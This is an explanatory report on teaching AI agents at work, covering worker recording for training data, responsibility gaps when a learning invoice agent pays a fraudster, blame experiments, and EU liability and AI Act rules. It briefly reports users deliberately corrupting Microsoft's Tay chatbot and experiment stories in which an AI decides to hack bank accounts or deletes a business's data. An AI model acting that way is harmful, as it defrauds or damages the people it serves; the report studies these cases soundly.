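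Of the 77 studies in the review's main table, 32 reported better performance and 18 reported greater trust. But 23 had no participants and 15 had fewer than ten. Most studies took place in laboratories, and the average number of participants was about 20 in studies up to 2019 and 32 in later ones. Kumar and colleagues also found that some studies reported accuracy without making clear whether it was the algorithm's or the team's. The review gives little basis for predicting how much a workplace would gain from mutual adaptation.

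The evidence from manufacturing is especially limited. The review includes a study that measured factory productivity and workers' well-being, and a concept for mutual learning in a pilot factory at TU Wien, a university in Vienna. Kumar and colleagues plan to develop ways to track what both people and machines learn in assembly and maintenance.

*Towards a Reference Software Architecture for Human-AI Teaming in Smart Manufacturing* (Haindl, Buchgeher and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a system might work with operators who clamp heavy parts into machines. The software would learn from operators' feedback which movement sequences are easiest on the body. It would ask the operator when its cameras couldn't see enough, and collect information when the operator did something unexpected. Late or wrong advice could slow the work or put the operator in danger. The paper presents a design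 that the project planned to test at three companies, so it can't show whether operators would find the questions helpful.

### Skills gained and lost

Teaching an agent can make people better at their jobs. A clerk who teaches one has to put unwritten rules into words and may notice that two colleagues follow different ones. But a clerk who only reviews the agent's finished entries gets less practice at making entries, and needs that practice to recognise when one is wrong.

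The next clerk may have a bigger problem, because the present one learned to recognize a suspicious bank notice by processing thousands of ordinary invoices, which the agent now handles. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents an economic model of this problem. In the model, when AI lets senior workers do more alone, there are fewer junior jobs in which newcomers can pick up unwritten knowledge, and competing firms automate more early-career tasks than would be best for society. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that an accounts department should let new clerks process some invoices themselves, even if the agent would be faster.

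### Recording workers to train agents

Some companies collect employees' expertise without asking them to teach. In April 2026, Meta began installing software on US employees' work computers that recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. According to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a company memo said staff could improve its models "simply by doing their daily work". Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote that agents should "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene" and do better next time, which would turn every correction into training data.

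Meta said that its models needed real examples of how people use computers, that it would not use the recordings to assess performance, and that it had safeguards for sensitive content. It was also planning to lay off 10% of its workforce, starting in May.

Meta employees could not at first opt out of the programme that recorded their activity, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against it. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that employees worried the programme would capture passwords and immigration documents, and that some feared the data would help build their replacements. Meta then let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes. Stan's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reports that Meta suspended the programme in June after sensitive data was left exposed inside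 the company. Meta has said that participation would be optional if the programme returned. It has not said whether it used the recordings to train a model.

Factory workers may have less chance to object. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a textile factory in Karur, India, where workers wore cameras that recorded their hands. Shoba Kirubakaran, who earns $90 a month packing aprons, learned from the reporter that the recordings were for training robots. Some workers elsewhere are paid by the hour for such recordings, but many appear to get no explanation. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, which studies technology's effects on people, called the practice exploitation.

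Ravi Shankar, who runs a company in Karur that sells such data, told NPR that robots would probably cost more than Indian workers. Kapoor also doubted that robots would soon be cheaper. Shankar said his Indian clients wanted robots for jobs they couldn't fill, such as tapping rubber trees. But his company also sells data to clients abroad, where wages may be high enough to make a robot worthwhile.

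### Why a worker might hold back

The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026) compares such training to the work of Frederick Winslow Taylor, who sent managers onto American factory floors in the early 20th century to write down what workers knew. A clerk's corrections to an AI agent record what the accounts department knows in much the same way, though the clerk can choose how much to explain.

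In a survey of 4,000 office workers by the consultancy Adaptavist, 35% said they withhold what they know from colleagues to protect their jobs (Workplace Journal, *AI job fears driving knowledge hoarding in workplaces, report finds*, 2025). The survey concerned sharing with other people, so it doesn't measure how many would withhold corrections from an agent.

Economists Joshua Gans and Peter Landry have modelled a worker whose job ends once an AI system has learned it. *Why training an AI replacement can create a dilemma for workers* (Nordqvist, 2026) explains that the employer can't easily threaten to dismiss a worker who teaches badly, because dismissal would also end the teaching. An employer that relies on wages alone may have to accept slower training. In the model, a guaranteed payment on completion solves this if it equals how much more the worker values the job than their next best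 option. For example, a clerk who values the job at $15,000 more than the alternative would need a $15,000 bonus. A clerk who doubted that the company would pay would still have reason to go slowly.

*Incentives for Digital Twins* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about workers who train an AI copy of themselves. In its model, a worker may give up some quality and convenience to keep their bargaining power over wages. An agent could therefore get poor feedback even from someone who knows how to give good feedback.

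*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2026) uses an economic model to show that giving each worker ownership of their own data can backfire. Workers in the study, which included an experiment with 1,039 employed Americans, nevertheless preferred this option. Suppose ten clerks know the same rules, and each would lose $5,000 in future pay if the agent learned those rules. Together they would lose $50,000, but the company needs only one of them to sell their data. A clerk who expects a colleague to sell anyway might accept almost any price. Cullen and colleagues find that collective ownership avoids this problem, because the group takes everyone's losses into account.

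*Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) lists intellectual property protection for workers' expertise among nine possible policies. Such protection would be hard to apply to a correction like the clerk's, because the $50 limit came partly from the supplier and partly from the company's habits.

Job losses may also happen without any dismissals. In *Artificial University*, Local 34-UNITE HERE, a union that represents 3,933 clerical and technical workers at Yale, describes "passive automation", in which employers give more work to AI and don't replace people who leave. The union has an interest in the issue, but the remedy in Gans and Landry's model wouldn't cover the process it describes. The clerk who taught the agent might keep their job until retirement, and the person who would have been hired next would get no bonus.

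## Who is morally responsible for a taught agent

The clerk had approved three suppliers' changes of bank after confirming them by phone, but the agent drew a rule from those approvals that led it to pay $4,200 to a fraudster. The fraudster is obviously to blame, but it is harder to say who else is, because nobody at the company decided that the agent should ignore a change of account.

### Control and knowledge

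Most theories hold people morally responsible for something only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, add that lacking control or knowledge is no excuse if the person is at fault for lacking it. For example, a clerk who pays a forged invoice has an excuse if the forgery was perfect, but not if it was crude and the clerk never opened it.

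*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several meanings of "responsible". A person can be a cause of an event, have a duty to prevent it as part of their job, be legally liable for it, or deserve moral blame for it. Being a cause is necessary for blame but isn't enough. The clerk's approvals helped cause the false payment, but that doesn't settle whether the clerk did anything wrong.

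Porter and colleagues follow the usual view that an AI system can cause an outcome but can't deserve blame for it, because it lacks something blame requires, such as understanding or the capacity to act for its own reasons. On this view, if no person deserves blame for what the agent did, the agent can't be blamed instead.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines put people in exactly this position. His argument has four steps:

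1. People can fairly answer for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A learning machine's behaviour changes through experience after it goes into use.
3. Its manufacturer and its operator therefore can't predict what it will do.
4. So neither of them can fairly answer for what it does, and nobody else is in a better position to.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up machines that learn, an option he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas can't bridge. A responsibility gap occurs when someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the usual conditions for being held responsible.

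### Testing the steps

The invoice agent changes through experience, but how much it changes without anyone noticing depends on the people who run it. Cursor tests each new version of its coding model before release, whereas in Microsoft's Power Apps a correction can alter an agent's work without anyone reviewing it. Matthias's argument is therefore much stronger for the Power Apps agent.

Nobody can predict a learning agent's individual actions, such as whether it will pay a particular invoice on a particular day, but tests can measure how often it makes mistakes. If it gets five in every 1,000 invoices wrong, an employer that handles 1,000 a month can expect about five mistakes a month and decide which kinds are unacceptable. Lang and colleagues call the inability to tell when an error will occur, or whom it will affect, an anticipatory gap.

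The team running the agent could also have foreseen this kind of mistake, since false bank notices are a common fraud and the team knew that the agent learned from approvals. Testing it with a few invented account changes would probably have exposed the rule.

Some changes are harder to foresee. The customer service agent in Shao and colleagues' study performed steadily for about sixty conversations, then suddenly got much worse. A company that had tested the agent after fifty conversations would have a good excuse for the first few bad replies, but not for going a year without testing it again.

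Requiring prediction and control for moral responsibility also leaves out earlier choices. A driver who falls asleep has no control when the car crashes, but could have stopped when they first felt drowsy. Lang and colleagues borrow the philosopher Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for a choice that leaves someone culpably ignorant later. People who install a system whose reasoning they can't inspect make such a choice knowingly. But refusing a more accurate system creates a similar problem, because it leaves people relying on their own biased and error-prone judgment.

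The employer is therefore accountable for letting the agent both learn on the job and pay invoices. Whether that was a bad decision depends on what precautions the employer took and how many false invoices the clerks paid before they had the agent.

### Replies to Matthias

Ezio Di Nucci, whose view Lang and colleagues discuss, places responsibility on whoever chose to delegate the task to the machine. For the invoice agent, that is the employer, since the clerk never chose to delegate anything. Some evidence suggests that ordinary people also hold delegators responsible, at least for tasks delegated to a person. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), an experiment with 149 people at a German university, participants who handed a task to another person were still blamed when it went badly. More participants delegated when they could use a machine (56%) than when they could use a person (46%),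 but the difference could be due to chance.

Lang and colleagues object that responsibility isn't always so clear when someone delegates a decision. They describe a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to an AI system with a better record. The system is wrong and the patient dies. Putting all the blame on the radiologist seems unfair, because deferring was the better policy and had usually been right.

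Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, defend a narrower version of the reply. A manager can be to blame for putting a car on public roads while knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. This version depends on what the manager knew, so it wouldn't cover an employer whose supplier had hidden that the agent learned from approvals.

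Others doubt that gaps are a serious problem. According to Lang and colleagues, Daniel Tigard agrees that someone must answer for such harms but denies that AI creates any gap. Simpson and Müller, in a 2016 paper that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that there will be gaps but argue that people can tolerate some of them. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and society still builds them. Simpson and Müller require that a new technology reduce the total risk and keep the risk to each person as low as technically feasible.

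Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, and that letting engineers decide would give them too much power over the answer. Agents that learn on the job also differ from bridges, which keep the design that the inspector approved. One night's training can make an agent's tests from last month out of date.

According to Ryan, Porter and colleagues' *What's my role?* (2023), Munch goes further and argues that a responsibility gap can be good, because it spares people unfair blame and the burden of hard decisions. Ryan and colleagues disagree because they think unclear responsibilities make unfair blame more likely and accidents harder to learn from. Christian List takes the opposite position to Simpson and Müller, and would tolerate new AI systems only if people can fill the gaps the systems create.

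People can fill a responsibility gap by volunteering to take responsibility. John Danaher argues that people can accept responsibility for a hard choice instead of passing it on, and Maximilian Kiener argues that saying "it was my fault" can itself make a person responsible for something that was nobody's fault before. Lang and colleagues propose dividing this responsibility in advance. Hospitals and their staff would explain an AI system's recommendations and answer for past harm, while the system's developers would try to anticipate errors and stop them from happening again. Under the same plan, the employer would explain the false payment to the real supplier and cover the loss, and the software company would repair the agent.

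Lang and colleagues make this proposal only for medicine and leave open whether it suits other fields. In an office, a clerk worried about losing their job may volunteer to take blame that belongs to the employer.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of several problems. They distinguish four, which the invoice agent could cause in these ways:

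| Gap | What is missing | In the accounts department |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for an avoidable harm | The clerk and the engineers each have a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to one another | The clerk can't tell the supplier why its money went to someone else |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain itself to citizens | If the department belongs to a city, residents can't find out who changed the payment rule |
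| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and can fulfil it | The clerk doesn't realise that releasing an invoice teaches the agent |

Large organisations have long had gaps in responsibility, because so many people contribute to a decision that nobody clearly answers for it. This is known as the "problem of many hands", and opaque AI makes it worse.

A measure that closes one gap can leave the others open. If an insurer repaid the $4,200, the clerk still couldn't explain the payment, and the company would have less reason to prevent another like it. Better explanations from the software wouldn't be enough either if they came only after the money was gone.

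The gap in active responsibility matters especially for an agent that learns from its users. Every correction affects the agent's future work, but a user who thinks they are only correcting today's invoice has no reason to consider how the agent will handle the next one.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to address all four gaps through "meaningful human control", an idea from debates about autonomous weapons. They use a version that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven, which has two conditions.

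The tracking condition requires the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures to respond to the relevant human reasons. The clerk released the three invoices because the suppliers had confirmed their new accounts. The agent responded instead to the match between invoice and order, so the arrangement failed the condition. A simple rule blocking payments to changed accounts until someone recorded a phone call would have met it, even if the agent could not recognize fraud.

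The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design, development and use who knows what the system can and can't do. That person must also understand that they may have to answer for its behaviour, and be able to do what this requires. In the accounts department, no one person knew enough to see the danger. The clerk knew about the phone calls but not that the software turned approvals into rules, and the engineers knew how the software made rules but had never heard about the calls.

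Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply their approach to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after its sensing system failed. The legal process focused on the operator in the car, who could have braked. But Uber had chosen to test unfinished technology on a public road, and the state's authorities had allowed such tests in order to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Uber and the authorities share some of the moral blame and owe the public an explanation.

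They also concede that a learning system that can reprogram itself may be incompatible with meaningful human control if nobody can show that it still responds to the right reasons. An agent that learns on the job could avoid this problem only if someone who understood both the work and the software checked its important changes. The proposal is more useful for designing such checks than for dividing blame after a company has failed to make them.

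### The teacher's share

Teaching an agent can have wider effects than using it, because a bad instruction affects one task, while bad feedback may affect every later task of the same kind, including tasks for people the teacher has never met. But the teacher doesn't decide what the agent learns from the feedback. In the clerk's case, the software inferred the rule from three approvals.

In the simplest version of the case, the people involved were in these positions:

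| | What they knew | What they could change | What they were paid to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | The three suppliers had confirmed their new accounts | Single invoices, and the comments on them | Invoices |
| Employer | Fraudsters send false bank notices | Who may approve payments, and how much time checks get | Whether the payment controls work |
| Team running the agent | Approvals become rules, and the software doesn't record phone calls | What the software records, which rules take effect and what the tests cover | Each update |
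| Model developer | Models sometimes draw rules that are too broad | The model and the advice that comes with it | The model in general, not this company's rules |

On these facts, the clerk helped cause the payment but deserves little or no blame. All three approvals were right, and the clerk had no indication that they would become a rule. The team has a weaker excuse because, although it didn't know about the phone calls, it could have asked the clerk how the department decides whether to release an invoice with a new account. Asking was part of its job and would have taken five minutes.

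The employer's share of the responsibility is at least as large as the team's. The employer knew about this kind of fraud and let the agent pay changed accounts without a second check. If the team had asked for time to test such payments and the employer had refused, most of the team's share would move to the employer. The developer is furthest from the mistake and couldn't have known about it, though its share would grow if it had advertised the agent as safe to handle payments unsupervised.

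The clerk would be more responsible if the company had explained that approvals teach the agent and had provided a box marked "confirmed by phone", which the clerk never ticked. The same would be true if the clerk had read the finished rule in the memory store and left it there. In either case the clerk would have had some knowledge of the danger and a way to prevent it. A clerk who stopped phoning suppliers because the agent seemed reliable would be at fault for that too.

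The shares of blame needn't add up to 100%. If the team skipped an obvious test and the employer removed an obvious control, each may deserve as much blame as if the other had done nothing wrong.

When many people teach the same agent, it is harder to blame any one of them. In the earlier example, 200 similar approvals together raised the probability of the payment from 5% to about 37%. Removing a single approval would have lowered it only to 36.6%. No clerk could have prevented the payment by acting differently once, so the main responsibility lies with the people who chose to combine the approvals and could see the total.

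The case is different when users teach an agent bad behavior on purpose. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was posting neo-Nazi messages within hours. Northern Public Radio reported that the company at first blamed users who had decided to "abuse Tay's commenting skills". Those users meant to corrupt the chatbot and deserve blame for it. But Microsoft had chosen to let anonymous strangers teach a public system, and it isn't surprising that some misused the opportunity.

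Teachers may also be less careful when other people bear the consequences. Neither the clerk who teaches the invoice agent nor the engineer loses the $4,200, for example. In *Artificial intelligence, ethics, and intergenerational responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval had people divide money between themselves and others, and used their choices to train an algorithm that would make such decisions for later participants. People who knew their choices would train the algorithm chose more generously, but only if it might later harm them too.

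### An apprentice, an animal and a child

People have long had to answer for learners whose behaviour they can't fully predict. Of these learners, an apprentice seems most like a taught agent. A good master checks everything at first, then lets the apprentice do simple jobs alone, and later harder ones. Throughout this time, the master answers for work that the apprentice wasn't ready to do.

But an apprentice in the accounts department would probably have overheard the phone calls, or asked why the clerk was making them. An apprentice also gradually becomes someone who can deserve blame. After five years, a bookkeeper who pays a false invoice can't simply blame whoever taught them. The agent never takes on any responsibility, however good it becomes, so the people around it have to share all of it.

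When a trained dog bites a visitor, people ask who trained it, who let it off the lead and whether it had bitten anyone before, rather than morally blaming the dog. The agent is similar in this respect, which supports the view that the employer has to answer for giving it access to the bank account, even if the clerk did the training.

The comparison with a dog fails because people know roughly what a dog can learn. People don't worry that a dog taught to ignore the postman will let a burglar into the safe, but the agent made about as large a leap when it went from three confirmed accounts to all changed accounts. A dog's owner is also often its trainer and can see how it behaves, whereas in a company the person who teaches an agent may never meet the person who decides what it is allowed to do.

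Parents don't deserve blame for everything their child picks up at school, but a company has less excuse when its shared agent learns a bad habit from one of fifty users. The company can choose who teaches its agent more freely than parents can choose their child's classmates, and it can restore an earlier version of the agent. More importantly, parents have to let a child make mistakes because the child has a life of its own to lead, and a company has no such reason to let an agent make payments before it is ready.

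The comparison with an apprentice is therefore useful for deciding how slowly to relax checks, and the comparison with an animal for deciding who is responsible for releasing an agent that learns. Neither comparison helps divide responsibility between the clerk who taught the agent and the employer who gave it access to the money.

### How the nearest person absorbs the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's use, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Ryan and colleagues use a similar term, "liability sink", for an operator who absorbs blame for system outputs that they did not create and may not understand.

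This could easily happen to the clerk. Suppose the employer responds to the false payment by requiring the clerk to approve every invoice with a new account. This is a real control if the clerk has time to phone the suppliers. But a clerk who gets 30 seconds and sees only the invoice and the order has no way to recognise a false account, so the approval adds little protection, even though the record now names the clerk as the approver.

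Good records can make this worse. The log of the false payment shows three approvals, each with the clerk's name and the time. It contains nothing about the meeting in which someone decided not to record phone calls, or about the test that nobody wrote. An investigator who follows the log will find the clerk's part first and may stop there. Porter and colleagues warn that singling out the person with the nearest causal link can make them a scapegoat and reduce the blame that others should bear.

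Blaming the clerk could also damage the agent's learning. A clerk who knows that any correction may later count as evidence against them has good reason to correct as little as possible. Ryan and colleagues recommend setting out everyone's safety tasks before an accident, and support a "just culture" in which people can report mistakes without fear of blame. For the invoice agent, this would mean writing down who approves the invoices and who decides what the agent may learn from those approvals.

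### How people assign blame in experiments

Experiments show whom people do blame, which may differ from whom they should blame. In Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, British and American participants read stories in which somebody lost money because a person and an AI system had hacked bank accounts. They rated the blame of each on a separate scale from 0 to 100. These are the averages from two experiments with about 160 people each:

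| Story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person orders the hacking and the AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| The person asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
| The AI orders the hacking and the person does it | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money and the person decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

When one party asked only for money and the other decided to hack, participants put more blame on the one that decided to hack, whether that was the person or the AI. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants blamed the person more, whether the person gave the order or followed it. These results suggest that colleagues will mostly blame the clerk if they see the clerk's approvals as an order to accept new accounts. They may blame the agent more if they think it inferred the rule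 on its own.

Carro and Lagnado also found that when they added a developer who had skipped safety tests to the story, people blamed the user less but the AI about as much as before. When they described the AI as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the average blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. People may therefore blame the clerk more for the false payment if they read an account that leaves out the engineers. However, these comparisons used different groups of participants, and the stories were about crime, not mistakes at work.

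Many people blame the AI itself, but if an AI can't be held responsible, someone else has to take that blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, including one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the company offering the AI, its user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the points again.

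Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 36% had given the AI some fault at first. In 71 of the 97 judgments that did so, the user or the victim ended up with part of it. One participant changed the points like this:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judgment | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| If the company took over the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
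| If everyone's share grew in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second judgment | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The company's share of the blame fell even though its product was no longer there to take any. Nguyen and colleagues call this kind of shift "blame leakage" and relate it to Elish's crumple zone. The figure of 71 counts every case in which the company did not take on all of the AI's share. If the company is instead expected to take on a proportional increase, blame leaked to the user or victim in 26 of 95 judgments. Some leakage may be reasonable, since the normal view is that people are responsible for an AI's fault, but not always the company that supplied it.

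In the interview study *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants also found fault with the person using a badly behaved AI. Experienced users often blamed that person's prompts. Colleagues in an office might similarly say that the clerk taught the agent badly.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, come closest to testing how people judge somebody who has taught an AI. They asked 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, who publishes an AI-written blog post after skimming it. The AI was either a standard model or one trained further on Robin's own writing. In one version the post was useful, and in another it was full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were when the model had learned from Robin:

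| Country | Credit for a useful post | Blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +14.3 | +1.8 |
| United States | +17.6 | −2.7 |
| Singapore | +17.6 | +3.7 |
| China | +5.1 | +5.3 |

In the first three countries, Robin got clearly more credit for a useful post from the personal model, but about the same blame for a harmful one. In China, the increase in credit was small enough to be due to chance. The increase in blame there was statistically significant at first, but not after the researchers controlled for participants' experience with language models and attitudes to technology.

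Robin was careless in every version, because publishing a post after a quick look is negligent no matter who trained the model. That carelessness may already have drawn so much blame that the training could add little. The clerk's case is different because the clerk was careful and the fault lay in what the agent learned. An experiment on that kind of case would have to vary what the teacher knew about the lesson.

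When people assign blame for an AI system's decisions, whether they can understand how the system works seems to matter less to them than who controlled it. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people, in which the system's ability to explain its decisions made no difference to how much participants blamed the system, its developers or its users. Their blame of the developers did depend on how much control they thought the developers had over a decision.

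Teachers sometimes blame themselves for an agent's mistakes. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), people taught a robot the Hokey Pokey by demonstrating the moves. When the robot got them wrong, four participants partly blamed their own teaching, for example because they had skipped a move. Five said the robot's spoken replies after each demonstration had made them believe it understood, until it made mistakes. An agent that answers a correction with "Got it, I'll remember that" could mislead the clerk in the same way. If it displayed the rule before saving it, the clerk could see that the phone call was missing, and would then share the blame for letting the rule stand.

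## How the law treats products that keep learning

Legal liability doesn't always follow moral blame. A manufacturer may have to pay for an injury even if nobody there was careless. The law also doesn't compensate some kinds of loss, so a careless company may owe nothing. Liability depends a lot on whether the harm is an injury or only a loss of money, as with the false payment.

Suppose a robot arm moves motor housings from a conveyor to a pallet. Over two days, an operator takes control eleven times to steer it around a stack of crates. The robot trains on these corrections overnight and keeps taking the wider path after the crates are gone. On the third morning, the arm swings into an aisle and breaks a packer's wrist. The operator's corrections made sense while the crates were there, just as the clerk's approvals were right.

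### When a learning product is defective

In the EU, the packer's claim against the manufacturer would rest on the Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). Manufacturers must compensate people for harm from defective products, even if they took every care. Software counts as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

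Only people can be victims under the directive, not companies, and it covers only some kinds of loss:

| Loss | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| The packer's injury, including lost wages | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| The packer's own phone, crushed by the arm | Yes |
| The factory's motors | No, because they serve only business purposes |
| The robot itself | No |
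| The $4,200 that the accounts department lost | No |

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. The recitals add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Recitals guide courts in interpreting a law but don't create duties by themselves.

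A court would therefore consider whether people near the robot were entitled to expect that no correction could send it into an aisle. The manufacturer couldn't defend itself merely by showing that the robot had learned the path from its users.

### Changes after the sale

Under the previous directive, from 1985, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the product went on sale. Faulty behaviour that an agent learned on the job would often qualify. The new directive keeps this defence but withdraws it if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control.

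A manufacturer has control if it changes the product itself, if it authorises or consents to someone else's change, or if it can still supply updates. For the robot, the result depends on who does the training:

| Arrangement | Within the manufacturer's control? |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer trains on the factory's recordings and sends out a new version | Yes |
| The factory trains the robot with a tool that the manufacturer supplied for this purpose | Probably |
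| The factory installs its own learning software against the manufacturer's instructions | Unclear if the manufacturer can still send updates, otherwise probably not |

Many factories will use the manufacturer's own training tool, and no court has yet applied the new definition to that arrangement. The manufacturer could argue that it consented to learning in general but not to eleven detours around some crates. The packer could reply that the manufacturer designed the robot to copy people's corrections, and it did. The packer has the better argument, because otherwise a manufacturer could sell a robot that learns and disclaim responsibility for everything it learned.

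The manufacturer's control also affects which version of the product a court judges. A court normally judges the product as it was when it went on sale, but if the manufacturer kept control after that, the court judges it as it was when that control ended. If a manufacturer was still updating a robot when an accident happened, a court could judge the robot as it was at the time of the accident.

Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the objective state of knowledge, so a manufacturer can't rely on its own ignorance. This defence would be weak here, because researchers have often shown that learning systems apply lessons too broadly. EU countries may also restrict the defence, or continue to exclude it if they already did under the old rules.

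The manufacturer would owe the packer no less because the colleague contributed to the accident. It might owe less if the packer was also at fault, for example by climbing over a barrier.

### What the injured person must prove

The packer has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. That could be very hard if the lesson is in the robot's weights, so the directive makes it easier. Once the packer has presented a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the records of each version. The court presumes that the robot was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury.

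A further presumption applies if technical complexity would still make proof excessively difficult. The packer then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions, for example by showing that the robot took the same path before it received any corrections.

The right to disclosure covers evidence the defendant has. If the factory keeps the recordings of the takeovers and the packer sues only the manufacturer, the packer would have to obtain them under other national rules.

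### Which products the new rules cover

The new rules apply to products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December 2026", which left out products sold on that day. A correction in May 2026 changed it to "after 8 December 2026", but the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives the original date.

If the factory bought its robot in October 2026, the packer's claim would fall under the 1985 rules even if the accident happened in 2028, and the manufacturer could use the old defence that the defect arose after the product was released. But a robot that changes enough might count as a new product, because under the recitals a substantial modification through continuous learning is treated as a new release at the time of the change. It is unclear how courts will apply this to hundreds of small nightly updates.

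EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws needed to put the directive into effect. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. But an injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so the packer's rights could temporarily vary by country.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk AI and to link a defendant's fault to what an AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims that a company used or supervised an agent carelessly therefore remain a matter for national law.

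### The AI Act's rules on change

The Product Liability Directive deals with compensation after an injury. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets duties that apply before any injury, most of them for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and AI that performs safety functions in some regulated products. The provider, which puts the system on the market, has more of these duties than the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority.

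Matching invoices is not on the list of high-risk uses, but evaluating workers' performance is. A deployer that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, so an employer would take them on if it started using the agent's record of corrections to rate its clerks. A deployer also takes on these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

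A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the act or alters its intended purpose. A system modified in this way needs a new assessment, even if the same company keeps using it. Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

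Suppose an agent ranks job applicants and learns from recruiters' corrections. Its provider might describe the planned changes like this:

| Later change | Within the plan? |
|---|---|
| Weekly retraining on corrections, with accuracy staying above 90% | Yes |
| Retraining that makes the agent reject qualified older applicants more often than the plan allows | No |
| Scoring applicants' facial expressions in video interviews | No |

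The difficulty is deciding how specific such a plan has to be. A plan that said only "the agent will learn from its users" would cover almost anything and make the exception meaningless, while one that listed every possible lesson would defeat the purpose of learning on the job. The most workable reading seems to be that the plan should set limits on results and require a test before each release, but this would cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

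Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which an agent's work shapes its later training data. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and address any remaining loops with suitable measures. For example, if recruiters interview only the applicants whom the agent ranks highly, the agent gets no feedback on how good the others were. The provider might have recruiters also interview a few applicants chosen at random.

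High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months may be too short for an agent that learns. If the accounts agent were high-risk, the company could legally delete the log of an approval before the approval's effect appeared nine months later.

The provider must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, override it and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A reviewer who gets 30 seconds per case and can't change the result wouldn't meet that standard.

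### The new timetable

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. These are the main dates for products that learn:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | New liability rules, for products released from that day |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
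| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk uses such as hiring (previously 2 August 2026) |
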